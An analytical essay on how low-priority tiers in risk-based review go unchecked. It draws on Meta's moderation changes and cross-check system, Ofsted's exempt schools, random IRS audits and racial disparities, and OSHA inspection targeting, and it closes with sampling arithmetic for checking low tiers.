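If a model wrongly clears a post, no reviewer sees it. Meta estimates how many of its removals are correct, but its *Precision* (2025) explains that the estimate uses samples of content the company has acted on, so it doesn't cover posts that the models cleared. If the models cleared a million posts and 1% of them broke the rules, 10,000 rule-breaking posts would stay up. Meta could estimate the true number by checking a random sample of cleared posts.

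Ranking by reach can also give bullying too low a priority. Suppose a video mocking a 13-year-old will reach 40 classmates and has a 60% chance of breaking a rule, while an insulting post about a film star will reach 100,000 people and has a 10% chance. A simple ranking multiplies the chance of a violation by the expected views and the harm per view. Even if each view of the video does ten times as much harm, the post about the film star scores about 40 times as high. Multiplying by views makes sense for a scam, where every viewer is a possible victim, but bullying mainly harms one person, and the 40 viewers may be everyone that person knows.

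### The January 2025 change

Until 2025 Meta used automated systems to look for every kind of violation. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said this had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta decided to keep looking proactively for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations.

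At about the same time, the company also turned off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them. It began requiring more certainty, and sometimes more than one review, before removing a post. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company loosened its rules on hate speech as well.

Proactive detection has stayed very high for the worst content. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Proactive detection of bullying, however, fell by about 20% over three quarters of 2025, according to Social Media Today.

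The 97% covers only content that Meta found or heard about, so it cannot show how much severe material got through. It also cannot show whether the change helped the severe tier. Meta's reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the fourth, which could reflect more effort, more abuse or both.

### Fewer wrongful removals

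Wrongly removing a post is also harmful, and can seriously harm someone who sells goods or organises a community online. Repeated removals can lead to a suspended account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI has deleted accounts by mistake and that AI often handles the appeals too.

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 75%. Even a 50% reduction would mean that many people kept posts that Meta would previously have removed by mistake.

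Critics reply that a company makes fewer mistakes whenever it removes less. SMEX, a digital rights group, calls the improvement a by-product of looking for fewer violations. Meta's figures suggest this is largely right. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals worldwide was still wrong that quarter. If the same was true in the United States, a 75% fall in mistakes would require a large fall in total removals.

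| For every 100 removals before the change | If 20 were wrong | If 10 were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removals after the change | 50 | 25 |
| Wrongful removals avoided | 15 | 7.5 |
| Correct removals lost | 35 | 67.5 |

On these assumptions, Meta left up between two and nine rule-breaking posts for every acceptable post it avoided removing. This could still be worthwhile if the rule-breaking posts were mostly mild insults and the acceptable ones mattered to the people who wrote them. The table probably overstates the loss, though, because the new rules allowed some posts that broke the old ones.

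The published totals also fell, though less steeply. EMARKETER reports that Meta took action on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassing content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.9 million a year earlier. For hateful conduct, the number fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million.

The share of removals that were correct has since risen slightly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, compared with more than 90% and more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a brief period.

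### What happened to harmful content

Meta's main measure of the harm that remains is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, or about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed this to a spike in March. It reported another rise in the third quarter of 2025 and no notable change from then to mid-2026. The early 2025 figure was about half the 0.14–0.15% reported in Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021).

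Violent and graphic content rose much more. Meta removes posts that glorify violence or celebrate suffering but allows some graphic posts about current events, often behind a warning (*Violent and Graphic Content*). The table combines the quarterly reports with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
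| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher again | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

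The share roughly tripled in eighteen months. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day would have gone from seeing about four of these posts a month to about twelve, if the estimates are comparable.

Meta's prevalence figures for late 2024 and mid-2026 may not be comparable. The figure doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of that year, and Meta attributed part of the rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes and part to its labelling. If better-trained reviewers began to recognise violations they had missed before, measured prevalence would rise even if people saw the same posts. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so the late 2024 and mid-2026 figures probably come from different methods.

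World events are also a plausible explanation, since wars produce more violent footage. Prevalence on Instagram rose by the same amount in the first half of 2026, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. But Meta owns both platforms, so a change in its practices could have affected both. The effects of these causes can also multiply. If a war doubles the supply of violent posts and weaker detection lets through 1.5 times as large a share of them, people see three times as many, and the increase can't be divided into separate amounts due to each cause alone.

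Some of the evidence does point to detection as a cause. Meta said that its efforts to reduce mistakes had increased violent content in the second quarter of 2025, and it had no obvious reason to make this up. Violent content fell by about a fifth when Meta adjusted its proactive detection later that year. Meta also reports that the share of Facebook views containing nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after it used language models to close gaps in enforcement. More detection seems to reduce the number of violations people see, so the earlier cut in detection probably increased it, by an unknown amount.

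Meta could settle much of this. It could have reviewers relabel a stored sample from 2024 using the current method, which would remove the effect of changes in measurement. It could also keep the old detection settings for a random group of posts and compare how often people saw violations there and among posts under the new settings. Even then, the result would show the effect of less scrutiny rather than the effect of tiering.

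### What prevalence leaves out

For bullying, the measure counts only violations that need no "deeper understanding of context or meaning", according to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*. A comment such as "nice shoes" can be a compliment or part of a campaign that has gone on for months, and a reviewer who sees only the comment can't tell which. The measure therefore excludes cases that depend on shared history, which may be among the most hurtful.

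Prevalence also gives most weight to popular posts. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one view. The video that 40 classmates watched would almost never appear in the sample, and it would also rank low in the review queue, because the queue takes reach into account. Meta could therefore neglect cases like this one for years with no visible effect on its main measure of harm.

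Prevalence also combines several kinds of failure. People may see a harmful post because nobody detected it, because a reviewer was slow, or because a reviewer made the wrong decision. The measure would not show how many of these posts stayed up because language models wrongly cleared them from the queue. It also depends on the rules in force. When Meta allows something it used to forbid, people still see it, but it no longer counts toward prevalence.

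A tiny share of views can still affect a large share of people. In the third quarter of 2021, bullying made up 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram. A user who saw 200 posts and comments a day would see one such item about every nine days on average. If the items were spread evenly among users, about half would see at least one in a week.

In 2021, Instagram ran a large survey that asked users directly about their experiences. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, described results from it to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. About 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. In a 2021 email to Meta's leaders, which he later made public, Béjar wrote that about half of Instagram users had had a bad experience in the previous week and that only 1% of them had reported it.

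These numbers are not estimates of rule-breaking, because people may count a rude but permitted comment as a bad experience or misremember when something happened, and an unwanted advance may come in a private message. But the survey can record a teenager's distress at a comment that looks harmless to a reviewer. The low rate of reporting has mattered more since January 2025, when Meta began relying more on reports to find lesser violations. If only one person in a hundred reports a problem, the company will not hear about most of what goes wrong in its low tier.

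The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared abusive comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after the change. It found that bullying and harassing comments rose from 15,700 to 39,900, and hateful ones from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports.

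Both could be right, because comments on politicians' pages are a small part of what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and abuse there could quadruple with little effect on an average across all views. Meta also judges content by its current rules, which are looser. But a raw count of abusive comments rises when people comment more, and arguments about politicians may have become angrier. The count is therefore better evidence of increased abuse toward one group than of Meta's change causing it.

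### Cross-check and whose stakes count

Meta has also given some posts extra review because of who posted them. When software or a reviewer decides that a post breaks a rule, Meta normally acts on that decision. Under a system called cross-check, if the account is on one of Meta's lists, the post stays up while other people review it. The lists have included governments, news organisations, celebrities and advertisers.

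The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation, examined the cross-check system in 2022. According to its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, a listed account's post could go through up to five reviews before Meta acted on it. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. A final decision took more than five days on average, and one post stayed in the queue for 222 days. The posts that waited longest were generally those that Meta rated as less severe.

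Such delays matter because most views happen while a post is new, as Meta told the Board. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

Other users had weaker protection. In 2021 Meta began using software to select posts from any account for a second look, based partly on how likely the removal was to be a mistake. But reviewers had to review posts from listed accounts first. If they did not reach an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision.

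Reviewers reversed about 70% to 80% of the decisions they reached in this second queue. The Board concluded that Meta was very probably making many wrongful removals among the posts that timed out. The rate among those posts may have been lower, since the software put the most likely mistakes first. This is another case of selective labels, because nobody had reviewed the posts that timed out.

Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules each day, so it clearly needed some system for catching mistakes. The Oversight Board pointed out that even at a hypothetical 99% accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes a day. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, which would be a much higher error rate.

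Meta chose which accounts to list for protection against errors partly by how senior the executives were who would have to deal with a mistake. Seniority is a reasonable estimate of how much a mistake matters to Meta, but a poor one of how much it matters to everyone else. A wrongful removal could cost a small trader a week's income without any executive hearing of it. The calculation also left out the people harmed by a listed account's post while it stayed up.

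The Board did not object to giving some accounts more protection, but it wanted Meta to put journalists, human rights defenders and others whose posts matter to the public ahead of its business partners. It also wanted Meta to hide severe violations while reviewing them and to stop running the system with a backlog.

Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It committed to eliminating the backlog for listed accounts, checking most of the lists every year, and separating business partners from public-interest accounts where it could. It said it already removed some extremely severe content while review was pending. In April 2024, it renamed the system for listed accounts Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

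Meta declined to let users apply to join the lists, to mark most listed accounts publicly, or to tell someone who reports a listed account that the process may take longer. It argued that disclosure would help people target those accounts or manipulate the system. It also refused to publish how many views harmful posts get while awaiting review.

That last figure would have been useful beyond cross-check. Meta measures harmful content in views and wrongful removals in posts, so outsiders cannot compare the two harms. The Board had asked Meta to report both in views, using predicted views for wrongly removed posts. Meta agreed to publish a regular report but would not commit to particular figures.

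### Unequal review by language and country

Reviewers cannot judge an insult or a threat well in a language they do not know. In 2022, the regional teams that did the first extra review under Meta's cross-check program had some knowledge of local languages. The more senior team, which could consider context and make exceptions, relied on translations and notes from the regional teams. Only about 0.01% of the posts that Meta had identified as breaking its rules reached reviewers who could do this through cross-check.

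Waiting times also varied by country. Decisions about listed accounts took about 17 days on average in Afghanistan and Syria, compared with 12 in the United States and just over five overall. People in Afghanistan and Syria, which were at war or recovering from it, were therefore exposed to harmful posts from prominent accounts for longer than most. Neglect of poor countries cannot be the whole explanation, because decisions were also far slower than average in the United States, where Meta has its headquarters.

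Meta has promised to use reviewers who speak the language of a post "wherever possible". It warns that this can slow review, because it may not have speakers of every language on duty at all hours, and that it sometimes has to rely on translation tools. A small language community may therefore have to accept either delay or poor translation for posts that Meta would review quickly and well if they were in English.

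A worldwide average can hide low accuracy in some languages. Suppose 95% of Meta's removals are in languages that it handles well, and 92% of those are correct. If only 70% are correct in the remaining languages, the overall figure is still 91%, the same as Facebook's in mid-2026. Meta samples content in multiple languages to make its estimate representative, but the average does not show how often Meta wrongly removes posts in any one language.

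The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detail. The largest platforms have to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each. Meta also breaks down EU governments' requests about content by country. The law does not require the same information for Amharic or Burmese, and counts of staff or requests do not measure how much harm reviewers miss.

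In October 2025 the European Commission charged that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content, through unnecessary steps and confusing design, and that people who appealed a decision could not add explanations or evidence. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*, reports that Meta has since cut the number of steps, added more specific categories and given users more ways to challenge removals, to avoid a fine. The case matters for the low tier everywhere in the EU because that tier depends on users' reports, and it works badly if people give up halfway through the form, whatever language they use.

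The Oversight Board also suggested using the rate at which reviewers reverse decisions to adjust how quickly and severely Meta acts on posts in different languages. Meta refused because it said a post should not be judged by the record of other posts from the same region. That objection is fair, but Meta could still use the rates to decide where to hire reviewers or retrain software, which would make decisions more accurate without prejudging any post.

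## Inspection and audit records of cases rarely checked

Government inspectors may not visit a farm, school or workplace for years if they think it is safe, and nobody checks it informally in the meantime. Records of what inspectors find when they do visit are therefore useful evidence of what can go wrong in a low-priority tier over a long period.

Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland and the sites they rated as low risk, such as septic tanks, dry cleaners and small oil stores. Most regulated sites are in this group. Black and Baldwin point out that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". These labels partly reflect the regulator's budget, as VioGén's cut-offs do. A regulator may label only as many sites high-risk as it has staff to deal with, and a division that wants more money may exaggerate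 its risks. Where riskier firms pay higher fees, a regulator that needs income has a reason to put more firms in higher risk categories.

### Why low-risk sites need attention

One farmer who washes out a milking parlour into a stream does little damage, but thousands of farmers doing the same can pollute a whole river. A regulator that scores each farm separately will rate them all as low risk. It would see a serious problem if it scored the practice itself.

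Sites also change. A factory may switch to different chemicals, waste may pile up at a depot that used to clear it quickly, or a good manager may leave. Officials told Black and Baldwin that such changes were hard to spot and often came to light only through complaints. Complaints help when pollution is obvious, as in their example of water turning purple, but are almost useless when it seeps from many fields at once.

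Some sites are scored wrongly from the start. Careful scoring costs money, and regulators rate sites as low risk partly to save money, so Black and Baldwin accept that the scoring has to be "broad brush". Low-risk sites therefore get the roughest scores, and mistakes there are likely to last longest because no inspector is due to visit soon.

### Matching the check to the site

Black and Baldwin propose dividing low-risk sites further. Some are low-risk by nature, like a dripping tap, while others are low-risk only because they are managed well, like a gas boiler serviced every year. In either group, the risk may be stable or may grow before the regulator's next review. The regulator should also consider whether the site's operator is willing and able to follow the rules. A stable site with a willing and able operator needs the least attention. A site needs the most if its low risk depends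 on good management and its operator is neither willing nor able.

They list 22 tools for regulators to choose from, including random visits, self-certification and inspections on a single theme. In a workshop, officials applied the scheme to septic tanks, of which Ireland alone has over 300,000. Most belong to households that rarely think about them and know little about treating sewage, and a badly built tank can contaminate groundwater. The officials quickly ruled out routine inspection because there are too many tanks. They preferred to sample the water downstream and look more closely wherever the results were bad. They would combine this with some random visits, self-certification, public information and better tank design.

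Water sampling deals with risks that add up, because it measures total pollution regardless of each tank's score. The housing association could similarly take moisture readings across its estates, however its software had classified each request.

Regulators can also rely on other organisations' inspections. England's Environment Agency cut its inspections of some pig and poultry farms from twice a year to once every three years, relying instead on annual visits by private companies that already inspected farms for supermarkets. Officials said the scheme was working well, but it had begun only in 2010. Similarly, Black and Baldwin's workshops showed that officials found the framework useful, which is much weaker evidence than a fall in pollution would be.

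Black and Baldwin also cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference to how fast compliance slips. If that holds generally, a regulator can inspect its low tier rarely without much loss of compliance. However, they warn that fewer visits work badly with firms inclined to game the system.

### England's exempt schools

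England tested very long gaps between inspections on its best-rated schools, though without a control group. In 2012 the government exempted primary and secondary schools rated "outstanding" from routine inspection to reduce what it saw as a burden on them. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still visit if a school changed significantly or if exam results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns.

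No such concerns arose at many schools, and the gaps between their inspections grew. In August 2017, 296 exempt schools had gone ten years or more without an inspection, according to the National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018). When the exemption ended in November 2020, about 1,460 of the 3,400 exempt schools (43%) had gone that long without a full inspection. The exemption probably saved little money. At the average cost of £7,200 per visit, visiting all 3,400 schools every five years would have cost about £5 million a year, roughly a ninth of what Ofsted spent on inspecting state schools in 2017–18.

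Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers 2021–22, the first full year after the exemption ended, when inspectors fully inspected 371 of the previously exempt schools. On average, their previous inspection had been more than 13 years earlier. Of these schools, 17% kept the top grade, while 62% dropped to "good", 17% to "requires improvement" and 4% to "inadequate". Whittaker's *Four in five ‘outstanding’ schools lose top Ofsted grade* puts the number that lost the top grade at 308.

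Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times from data alone and had never found the results worrying enough to visit. Yet about one in five turned out to be below "good". During the exemption, inspectors made 2,900 visits to outstanding schools, mostly because of a concern, and about 20% of those visits also ended in a grade below "good". On its face, the similarity between the two rates suggests that the data were a poor guide to which schools were in trouble.

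The comparison is rough, because the visits took place in different years and under different criteria, and some followed a harmless change such as taking on a new age group. The data were also of some use, since about 1,900 of the 3,900 schools rated outstanding in 2012 lost the grade during the exemption, usually after a risk assessment prompted a visit.

### Why so many schools lost the grade

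A lower grade does not necessarily mean that a school got worse. Ofsted had changed its criteria since most of the schools' last inspections, and about a fifth of the 3,400 had last received a "reduced tariff" inspection, a lighter type used between 2006 and 2009. Ofsted acknowledges that any decline could have happened years earlier under a different head teacher. Losing the top grade is also usually a small change, since most schools drop only to "good". The most serious harm in these figures is at the 3% of the 371 schools, or about 11, that inspectors judged were failing to keep children safe.

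Ofsted also started with the schools that had gone longest without inspection, and later results were much better. The table uses figures from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) for full inspections of schools previously rated outstanding, most of which had been exempt.

| School year | Outstanding schools inspected | Kept the grade | Fell below "good" | All schools fully inspected: below "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
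| 2021–22 | 419 | 16% | 22% | 32% |
| 2022–23 | 579 | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| 2023–24 | 1,214 | 39% | 6% | 16% |

Over the three years, about 11% of these schools fell below "good", close to the 10% of all English schools that were below it in August 2024. An old "outstanding" grade was therefore only weak evidence of a school's current quality. In every year these schools did better than the average school that had a full inspection, but that average is easy to beat because it includes schools with a poor record and schools that Ofsted visited because it was worried about them.

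Whittaker reports in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that the share of previously exempt schools keeping their "outstanding" grade rose to 40% in 2023–24. Ofsted told Whittaker that it knew of "no clear reason" for the improvement. John Jerrim, an education researcher, thought the order of inspections might explain it. Others thought inspectors had become gentler after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher. The head of one group of schools said schools had learned to "play the game" under the criteria introduced in 2019. If inspectors did become gentler, the later figures overstate how good these schools were.

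The order of inspections is a less convincing explanation for secondary schools. FFT Education Datalab (2022) examined 104 secondary schools that had a full inspection in 2021–22. About half had gone 14 years or more without one, and 35% of those kept the grade, which implies that about 15% of the rest did. The schools that had waited longest also tended to score better on Progress 8, which measures how far pupils advance between the end of primary school and their exams at 16. A school could go 14 years without a visit only if its data stayed good, so strong schools may have been more likely to wait that long. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that schools steadily decline when nobody inspects them.

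The same analysis gives some reason to trust the inspectors. Exams were cancelled in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so the inspectors had no recent results to look at. When the 2022 results came out, 22 of the 26 schools that had kept the top grade had Progress 8 scores of at least 0.5, which is well above average.

Ofsted's shorter visits, which check whether a school still deserves its grade, allow a somewhat fairer comparison. Among the outstanding schools that had these visits in 2023–24, inspectors doubted the grade at 38% of those that were previously exempt and 26% of the others. Both groups faced the same criteria in the same year. But nursery and special schools were never exempt, so the groups contain different kinds of school, and the gap may not be due to the exemption.

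Amanda Spielman, then Ofsted's chief inspector, said the 2021–22 results showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better". This fairly answered ministers who had hoped that freedom from inspection would raise standards. But to show that the exemption made schools worse, Ofsted would have needed to keep inspecting a random group of outstanding schools throughout the exemption.

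### How missing inspections keep a risk score low

Ofsted had exam results even for the schools it did not visit. But if an organisation learns about errors only by looking for them, a low risk score can last indefinitely, however wrong it is. This is the selective labels problem, and it can arise even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 garages and 10,000 dry cleaners, and 10% of each break the rules. Out of habit, inspectors visit half of the garages and 1% of the dry cleaners. They find 500 violations at garages and 10 at dry cleaners. The regulator then trains software on its records, which list no violations for unvisited sites. According to those records, 5% of garages break the rules and 0.1% of dry cleaners do, so the software rates garages as 50 times as risky. The regulator divides the next year's visits in the same proportion, inspectors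 again find 50 times as many violations at garages, and the new records seem to confirm the score.

Collecting more records of this kind doesn't help. Testing the software on records set aside for testing doesn't help either, because they contain the same gap. The software could predict those records very accurately and still be wrong about 990 of the 1,000 dry cleaners that break the rules.

A more careful regulator would leave out the sites nobody had visited and calculate the share of visits that found a violation. That would correct the error if inspectors chose at random which garages and dry cleaners to visit, but they tend to choose suspicious ones. If they visit a tidy-looking site only after a neighbour complains, their records contain nothing about tidy-looking sites with no neighbours.

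Bad luck can also make a low score permanent. Suppose the regulator begins with ten random visits to each kind of business. If 10% of dry cleaners break the rules, there is a 35% chance that the ten visits will find no violations. If the regulator then concludes that dry cleaners are safe and stops visiting them, it will never discover its mistake. An estimate that is too high does much less damage because it tends to get corrected. If three of the ten garages break the rules, the regulator will visit more garages and soon discover that the true rate is about 10%.

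The same thing can happen to the housing association. If inspectors never look at damp patches, its records will show almost no mistakes about damp, and software trained on those records will classify damp as needing no inspection.

### Random tax audits

Random selection breaks this loop, because the score no longer determines which cases get checked. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has a programme that audits randomly chosen returns. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used its results from 2010 to 2014. Each year the IRS chose roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns, about one in 10,000, and examined them almost line by line. These returns made up only about 2% of all those audited for 2014.

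The IRS samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others, but it knows each return's chance of selection. Analysts can therefore weight the results to represent everyone who filed a return, including people the usual selection methods would never pick. The number of cases an organisation needs to sample depends on how rare the errors are.

Researchers can also use random audits to test a new way of choosing cases without trying it on anyone. Elzayn and colleagues ranked randomly audited tax returns by a given rule, simulated auditing only the top-ranked ones, and added up what the real audits of those returns had found. Ordinary audit records can't be used for this test because they contain no results for the returns that the old rule passed over.

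The method puts honest taxpayers through a long examination that they did nothing to provoke. Even a line-by-line audit can miss hidden income, though Elzayn and colleagues say this is mainly a problem among the very rich.

### Who gets audited

Elzayn and colleagues studied whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The agency does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it, and checked their assumptions against North Carolina voter records, which list race. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of the rest.

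Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others, although software made most of the selections and did not use race.

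An obvious possibility is that Black claimants made larger errors. To check this, Elzayn and colleagues had to compare audit rates among people who had underreported by the same amount. For each racial group, the calculation was

audit rate among people who underreported by a given amount = (share of audited people who underreported by that amount × the group's overall audit rate) / share of everyone in the group who underreported by that amount

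Ordinary audits show what share of audited people underreported by a given amount, but only random audits can show that share for the whole group. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 10% of those it audits had underreported by about $5,000. If random audits show that 5% of the whole group had underreported by that amount, the audit rate among those people is 6%. The actual audit rate was higher for Black claimants than for other claimants at every level of underreporting.

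### How the choice of target decides who is checked

The racial gap arose largely because the IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looked for overclaimed credits, which are only part of what a person may owe. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different targets, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. The table gives their lower estimates of the gap under each target. "Total underreporting" includes both overclaimed credits and unpaid tax.

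| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

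Changing the target reverses the gap because each target leads auditors to different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often come from a dispute over who may claim a child, and the rules are hard to apply when parents are unmarried or a child moves between homes. Black claimants made this kind of error more often. The largest sums came from people, disproportionately not Black, who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough to qualify for the credit. Audits aimed at overclaimed credits mostly miss these people. As with the health-spending score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the disparity comes largely from the choice of target.

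The target accounts for only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited those who overclaimed most, the racial gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of about 2. Part of the rest may come from prediction errors. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's name.

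The IRS has a financial reason for its choice. It usually checks claimed credits by post, and auditing a return costs about $23 on average if it has no substantial business income, compared with about $370 if it does. Switching the target would raise the share of audits that examine returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and would raise the average cost of an audit about tenfold. Each audit would also find about $4,200 more in underreporting, which Elzayn and colleagues conclude would far exceed the extra cost.

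That conclusion depends on whether the IRS can spend more. By the same averages, audits chosen by predicted credit overclaims would find about $180 for each dollar of staff time, compared with about $30 for audits chosen by predicted total underreporting. An agency with a fixed budget and no aim besides revenue could reasonably prefer the cheap audits. But some of the savings are misleading, because the IRS generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not answer its letter. People may not answer because they did not understand the letter or could not get the documents, so a cheap audit can take money from someone entitled to it.

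Tax audits also differ from hospital triage in who benefits from attention. A patient in the top tier gets help sooner, but a taxpayer in the top tier may have a refund frozen for months and may be discouraged from claiming the credit again. Most taxpayers in the low tier are glad to be there, and everyone else bears the cost of the tax they don't pay. Knowing that a tier gets little review is therefore not enough to tell who is underprotected.

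Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* that choosing which risks matter is always partly a political decision. They describe regulators as influenced by their theories, their resources and the need to protect their reputations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bank regulators concentrated on whether each bank was sound, because economists thought that was enough, and overlooked the danger from the connections between banks. Elzayn and colleagues trace the heavy auditing of people who claim the tax credit to a political deal in 1997, in which the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in return for Republicans preserving the credit's funding.

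### Behaviour at a known threshold

People may also change what they report to stay in a low tier. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied Spanish firms, which the tax authority monitors more closely once their revenue passes €6 million. An unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below that threshold. The effect was stronger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail, which suggests that firms try hardest to avoid closer monitoring when the authority has records to compare with their returns.

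A cluster of firms just below the line does not show whether each one hid sales or held back from growing. Either way, some are there to avoid attention, so the group is not a typical set of slightly smaller firms. The tax authority could move the line, but firms that learned of the change could adjust again.

The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their chances of an audit, and Elzayn and colleagues could not publish what they had learned about them. But this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to discover a poorly chosen target. Random checks avoid this trade-off because an organisation can announce that it makes them without revealing whom it will choose.

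Thresholds in AI systems can lead to the same behaviour. If the association's software approves any repair under £200 without a check, a dishonest contractor can split a £900 job into five invoices. Tenants may also learn that mentioning gas brings someone the same day. They might understandably mention it when the problem is only damp, but inspectors would then have to divide their time between real gas leaks and damp patches.

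### Workplace inspections and better targeting

None of this means that inspectors should stop targeting. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In one programme, OSHA randomly chose which workplaces to inspect from a list of those with high injury rates, so similar workplaces on the list that it had not chosen could serve as a control group.

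On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%. This is much stronger evidence that inspections help than the English school grades provide. It is also more encouraging than the research that Black and Baldwin cite, which mostly concerned compliance with rules. An inspection might make a workplace safer even if the workplace breaks about as many rules as before.

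Johnson, Levine and Toffel then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using those predictions. Unlike most of the evidence on tiering, this estimate compares two uses of the same effort, and it supports more precise targeting. But every workplace in the study was on OSHA's list because of its high injury rate, so the results cannot show how many injuries inspections would have prevented at workplaces that reported few, including any that kept their reported injuries low to stay off the list.

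## Safeguards for low-priority cases and how well they work

Better targeting helps only if serious cases get onto the list that inspectors choose from. An organisation can look for serious cases missing from that list by checking some low-tier cases at random, giving every case a minimal check, or letting the people affected ask for another look. It can also test its reviewers and limit their workload.

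### Random samples of the low tier

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 0.5% of the cases in a low tier belong in a higher one. If reviewers check n cases at random, the chance that they find no misplaced case is 0.995ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is 598, so about 600 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The same arithmetic limits what reviewers can conclude when they find no serious cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Reviewers who find none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. For 600 checks that limit is 0.5%, or 4,950 serious cases in a tier of 990,000. To lower it to 495 cases, they would need to find none in 6,000 checks.

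These figures assume that reviewers recognise every misplaced case they see. If they recognise only 80%, they need about 750 checks to have the same chance of finding one. An inspector who only rereads a tenant's message will miss whatever the tenant left out, so a sample check may require a visit.

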